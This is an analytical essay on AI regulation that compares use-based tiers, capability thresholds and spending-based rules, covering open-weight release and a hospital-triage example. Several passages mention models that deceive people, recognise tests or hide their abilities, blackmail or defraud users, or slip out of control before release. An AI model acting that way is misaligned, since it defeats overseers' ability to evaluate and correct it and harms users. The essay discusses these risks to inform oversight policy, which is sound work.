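| Danger | Use-case tiers | Capability categories |
|---|---|---|
| Help for novices making weapons | Missed: no company declares this purpose | Caught: testers can measure how much a model helps |
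| Specialised biology models | Missed: research is exempt and not on the lists | Partly caught: tests are possible, but most duties cover only general-purpose models |
| Cyberattack | Missed: hacking is not a listed use | Caught: the EU requires leading developers to assess it |
| Loss of control before release | Missed: the model has no use yet | Partly caught: companies have thresholds, but legal duties may start only at release |
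| Infrastructure accident | Partly caught: lists cover control systems but few warning tools | Missed: a very weak model can cause one |
| Military use | Missed: general AI laws exclude defence | Partly caught: duties cover a general-purpose model but not the weapon built around it |
| Gradual social change | Partly caught: lists include some of the uses, but regulators assess each system alone | Partly caught: some developers test persuasion, but nobody adds up total reliance |

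### Gaps that lawmakers could close

Some of these gaps exist only because legislators chose to leave something out. The EU could delete the AI Act's military exclusion without changing how the Act's list of uses works. An army knows what it is buying a targeting system for, so a list of military uses would be no harder to write than a list of civilian ones. The Biden administration wrote such a list for US national-security agencies in 2024, but the next administration rescinded it.

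The gap for specialised biology models is also easier to close than it looks, because the maker of a protein-design tool, unlike the maker of a general assistant, has a definite purpose to declare. Legislators could repeal the research exemption and add the design of proteins or viral genomes to the list. For a similar reason, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) leave narrow models out of the rules they propose in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They think more targeted laws should apply, because someone who builds a model to make compounds more toxic intends the harm or can foresee it.

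Their own example shows that such a law would be hard to keep narrow. Researchers asked a program normally used to find medicines to look for the most toxic molecules it could, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. A law that listed this program would also impose duties on a lot of harmless drug research.

Other gaps would remain however legislators changed the law. No list of declared uses can include a novice's private plan to make a weapon. A capability threshold low enough to flag Oko, the crude Soviet warning system that falsely reported five missiles in 1983, would also cover most software. Gradual social change would also remain a problem, because both approaches assess one system or model at a time.

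Lawmakers could partly address the risk of losing control of a model before its release. They could narrow the AI Act's exemption for testing, but they could not remove the delay between training a model and finding out what it can do.

### The case for classifying by use

Supporters of use-case tiers argue that harm depends on context. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, for example, an AI system that compares a worker's sales with the company average is not high-risk if only the worker sees the result. If the comparison goes to a manager for appraisals, the system is evaluating the worker's performance, which is on the list of high-risk uses. Testing the underlying model could not distinguish these two products.

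Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the same idea to misuse in 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI safety is not a model property*. A phishing email can read like any other work email. The malicious part is the attachment or the linked web page, which the model has no access to. Developers therefore can't make a model refuse to write phishing emails without making it refuse all emails.

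This argument is convincing about what a model can reasonably refuse, but it doesn't mean regulators can ignore what a model can do. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want testers to find out how much the best models help attackers, so that defenders get an early warning. That is a capability test, though they would use the results mainly to improve defences outside the model. A developer can also use such results to decide who gets access, as Anthropic did when it limited Mythos Preview to selected partners.

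The next premise is that the same ability can serve good and bad ends. Most of the questions an attacker would ask about a pathogen concern ordinary biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of never helping an attacker. Similarly, a propagandist can ask a truthful model for accurate summaries of the news and add misleading context afterwards. AI as Normal Technology cites research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times more than false information did. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences should be placed where attackers use a model's output, such as in email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

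Those defences work best against frequent attacks that each do limited harm, because defenders learn from the ones that get through. Email filters have improved this way for about two decades. An engineered pandemic could do too much harm for this approach to be acceptable. For dangers of that size, it can be worth refusing some legitimate requests and giving verified biologists fuller access.

Some of the evidence has also changed since 2024, when Narayanan and Kapoor reported that open models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection beyond what existing models and other tools already posed. Two years later, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems. An open model with that ability would probably add much more risk when assessed by the same method. Their argument about biology has held up better. They said the hard part of making a pathogen was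 the physical work, and the 2025 laboratory trial found no clear effect of AI on how many novices completed its central tasks.

Those who favor classifying by use allow some exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. This seems right, and it changes the question from which approach is correct to which dangers each should handle.

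Another argument for use-case tiers is that regulators know their own sectors. People who assess medical devices understand how a diagnosis goes wrong. EU law already requires an outside body to check all but the simplest devices, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026). A new AI agency would need years to learn what these assessors know.

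But expertise of this kind helps only when the danger arises inside a regulated sector, and no sector regulator supervises a person who tries to grow a virus at home. Anderljung and colleagues accept that sector rules are valuable, but expect them to leave some severe risks unaddressed. Dangerous abilities may reach unexpected users, and criminals and hostile governments are much harder to regulate than hospitals.

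Rules on use can also reach further than their supporters expect. When OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o in May 2024, a researcher turned on his phone's camera and asked the model to guess his emotional state. In Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, Dean Ball asked whether this made ChatGPT unlawful in European schools and workplaces, where the AI Act bans emotion recognition. He was responding to Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who had argued that rules based on use often cover far more than rules aimed at a specific technology.

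Ball instead preferred laws based on conduct. Fraud is illegal whatever tools the fraudster uses, and legislators would change the law only where it was too burdensome or failed to anticipate a new crime. This approach avoids classifying AI and is a good way to handle fraud and many other ordinary harms. It gives much less protection against a mass-casualty attack, because the law would mostly apply afterwards and the attacker may not expect to survive to be punished.

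### The case for classifying by capability

Lawmakers cannot list every use in advance. Anderljung and colleagues note that a model can gain abilities suddenly during training, and that users keep discovering new ones after release. People found, for example, that language models solved problems better when asked to reason step by step. Connecting a model to a search engine or other software can also extend its abilities, even if the model itself hardly changes. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that AI may make possible new kinds of scientific, commercial and military activity, which legislators without technical training would find very hard to foresee.

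The same uncertainty weakens tests of models. An article in Fortune (2026) questions whether anyone could predict what a system will do with a tool created after a regulator certified the system. It proposes continuous evaluation in real use, which it compares to how society regulates driving and medicine.

Nobody could list every harmful use of a general assistant, but the main routes to mass casualties depend on a fairly small number of abilities, and testers can check for these again whenever a developer retrains a model or gives it new tools. This favours classifying catastrophic risks by capability, but not ordinary injustices, since a hiring tool can treat people unfairly without any unusual ability.

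Another argument is that a model may develop dangerous traits in training, such as a tendency to deceive people, and a business that later buys access to it has little chance of detecting or correcting them. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that users may be the victims, if a model defrauds or blackmails them. Making users responsible for preventing this would make little sense.

Developers can see these traits better, but not completely, because a model may recognise a test or hide what it can do. They also know little about how people will use the output. Anderljung and colleagues concede that the harm may depend almost entirely on context that developers can't see while building the model. An altered photograph, for example, may be harassment or part of an artwork its subject agreed to. A hospital can compare a triage tool's ratings with what later happened to its patients, which the model's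 developer usually can't.

A law that classifies models directly by capability could also discourage developers from looking for dangers. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado proposes that Congress have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, define frontier models by the capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update the definition regularly. That definition would track the danger more closely than a fixed compute threshold does. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous trait brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed the same problem with developers' own tests for misuse, since a company that builds a very good test of hacking ability may have to admit that it is releasing a model hackers can use.

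The remedy is to base the duty to test on training compute or company spending, rather than on test results, and to have outsiders run some of the tests. A developer then has much less to gain from not knowing what its model can do, and the results can determine which safeguards the model needs.

### Open-weight release

The strongest reason to classify a model before release is that nobody can recall published weights. A company that hosts its own model can close accounts, improve its filters or withdraw the model. After it publishes the weights, other people can copy them, run them privately and remove the safeguards.

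Even a limited release can let a model spread beyond its intended users. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week. Running a finished model costs far less than training one, so a frontier model could be misused by many more people than could build it. Theft can spread a model in a similar way, even before the developer has released anything.

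A use-case tier offers little protection for downloadable models, because attackers do not declare what they plan to use them for. A capability category can at least require the developer to test a model before deciding whether to publish it. Those tests should assume that attackers will remove the safeguards and train the model further.

Open release also has benefits. It lowers the cost of using AI and lets academics study larger models than they could otherwise afford, which helps outsiders hold developers to account. Defenders can benefit too. Hugging Face, for example, used an open-weight model to analyse the July 2026 attack.

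Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want regulators to consider only marginal risk, and to assess it separately for each kind of misuse. Using this method in AI as Normal Technology, they judged that open models added substantial risk for intimate images made without consent but little for vulnerability detection. They also acknowledge that closed models may have a safety advantage, because a company can review hundreds of requests from one account and identify misuse afterwards, which is much easier than judging each request as it arrives. In 2024, however, developers had published very little about how well their monitoring worked.

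Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good but suggest delaying it for models with dangerous capabilities, much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the affected company has had time to fix it. Some of the paper's contributors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which could gain commercially if rivals found it harder to give models away. That is a reason to examine the proposal carefully, but it doesn't change the fact that LLaMA leaked.

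The comparison works well for hacking. Delaying publication by several months would let defenders use the model to find and fix flaws in widely used software before attackers had the same help. The comparison works less well for biology, where the equivalent of a patch might be a vaccine, better ventilation in public buildings or universal screening of DNA orders. These take years, so a developer that waited for them might never publish.

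### Rules triggered by a company's spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a third option, regulating the large developers themselves. Their sample rule would cover any company that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI. They would keep some rules for models and uses but rely on them less.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare drug regulation with bank regulation. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise the whole bank because bad management can quickly make a safe financial product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks, since they keep changing their models and much of the danger depends on how they run their companies.

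Some dangers do not come from any one model's features. A foreign government could steal a training method and build a powerful model of its own, or an employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Two models could also be dangerous only in combination. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent without secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model with that information. Both might pass separate tests, even though the agent could use the weaker model's information.

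A company-based rule also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly retrain and combine their models. A covered company could instead report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found. It would also have to report any major decisions between those dates that were likely to increase capability or risk substantially.

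This would have been useful in the months before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's spending was already far above $1 billion, so a rule on how such companies isolate and monitor their agents could have applied from the first day of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say what the duties should be, but they describe a range from public disclosure to inspections as strict as those at nuclear power plants.

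A company might try to stay below the spending threshold by splitting into subsidiaries. Three subsidiaries that each spend $400 million would all be below it, although together they spend $1.2 billion. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one. So few companies are at the frontier that such a split would be fairly obvious.

It would be a much bigger problem if dangerous abilities spread to smaller companies. Suppose a firm spends $40 million on a model that gives novices as much help with weapons as the best models did two years earlier. Its spending is one twenty-fifth of the limit, so it has no duties under the rule. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this gap. If only a few smaller firms had such models, a second rule with a lower limit might work for a time. Beyond that, they recommend investing heavily in protecting critical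 infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models.

Their sample definition has two further gaps. It covers only research aimed at models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, which would exclude most specialised biology companies. It would also exclude a small supplier of power-grid control software.

Legislators can combine triggers. A law could cover every company that has trained at least one model above a compute threshold, and then regulate the company's conduct as a whole, including its work on models below the threshold. California already adds a revenue test to its compute threshold, but several of its duties still apply only to models above that threshold.

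### One model in four settings

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Tests show that the model can give novices meaningful help with known biological weapons. One customer builds it into a tool that hospital emergency departments use to rank patients by urgency. The developer also offers the model to the public as an assistant, publishes the weights of one version, and lets its own staff use it.

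The table sorts all four under the EU's rules. The capability class is the same each time because the model is the same.

| Setting | Use-case tier | Capability category | What a combined scheme adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital triage | High-risk | Systemic risk | Checks on patient data and human oversight, as well as weapons tests |
| Public assistant | Depends on how the company markets it | Systemic risk | Weapons safeguards even if the marketing is narrow |
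| Open weights | None until someone adopts a listed use | Systemic risk | Tests before publication, and duties for a firm that later adopts a listed use |
| In-house use | None unless staff adopt a listed use | Probably systemic risk, though some legal duties are disputed | Rules on testing and staff access, if the law covers internal use |

Osborne Clarke reports that the draft guidelines class a hospital triage system that prioritises emergency patients as high-risk, even if it makes no clinical assessment. They do not class software that only manages appointments as high-risk. If the triage system also gives clinical guidance about individual patients, it will probably count as a medical device. Its maker would then have to comply with both medical-device law and the AI Act's high-risk rules, including those on data, documentation, human oversight and registration.

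A hospital's checks on a triage tool could reveal that it rates chest pain in women as less urgent than it should, which a weapons test would miss. The same checks would not reveal that the model can help someone make a pathogen.

The duties for general-purpose models, which address the less obvious of the two dangers, already apply. The high-risk duties for triage begin in December 2027 at the earliest. In the meantime, a hospital has to rely mainly on existing medical law and its own judgement.

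Even if careful marketing keeps a general-purpose public assistant out of the high-risk class, people will still ask it for help in emergencies. Osborne Clarke thinks a chatbot that assesses the urgency of a mental health crisis and directs the response could be in scope. The assistant may do something similar for users who never read its terms.

The developer's duty to assess weapons risk does not depend on any of this. The developer also has practical ways to respond, because it hosts the assistant and can watch for misuse.

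If a hospital software firm downloads the open-weight model and sets it up for triage, the firm takes on the duties of a high-risk provider under the European Commission's reading of Article 25. The firm is also well placed to test the tool on real patients.

The AI Act excuses developers from some documentation duties if they publish a model under a free and open-source licence, but not if the model poses systemic risk. The developer of a systemic-risk model would therefore still have to assess the weapons danger before publication. It could not decide whether to publish from the systemic-risk label alone, because the model would have the same label if it were offered only as a hosted service. A scheme that classifies by both use and capability therefore needs to consider the form of release separately. If a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons, a regulator could allow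 a hosted service with strong safeguards but forbid publication of the weights.

If the developer's own staff use the model to rank job applicants, the hiring system is high-risk even though the company doesn't sell it. The list doesn't apply if they use the model for research, but the weapons result would still count under the company's own framework. California also requires large developers to summarise the catastrophic risks of internal use.

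EU duties apply less clearly to models that a company has not released, and the duty to report incidents is especially unclear. Herbosch notes that OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty may be part of the reason. Lawmakers who want to cover unreleased models would have to say explicitly that the duties begin before release.

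A combined scheme can divide assessments between the developer and the firms that use its model. Suppose 200 firms build products on this model and 30 of them sell products for listed uses. If every firm had to assess the weapons risk, all 200 would repeat the same work, mostly without the access needed to do it well. If the developer assesses that risk once and the 30 firms each assess their own use, there are 31 assessments in total. Maldonado also favours keeping the two sets of rules separate, with cross-references where they meet, so that laws on catastrophic risk do not expand to cover every harm AI can do.

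The duties overlap most in documentation, cybersecurity and incident reporting. The triage firm can reuse much of the developer's documentation about the model, but it still has to test the finished tool, because its instructions and patient data affect the results. The developer also has to secure the model against attacks, and the triage firm has to secure the tool.

If the developer updates the model and the tool then begins to underrate heart attacks, the triage firm will probably see the harm first, but only the developer may know what changed. A law could require the developer to announce significant updates in advance and keep the old version available while customers test the new one. If a patient dies, both companies should have to report what they know, even if the regulator receives two reports about the same death.
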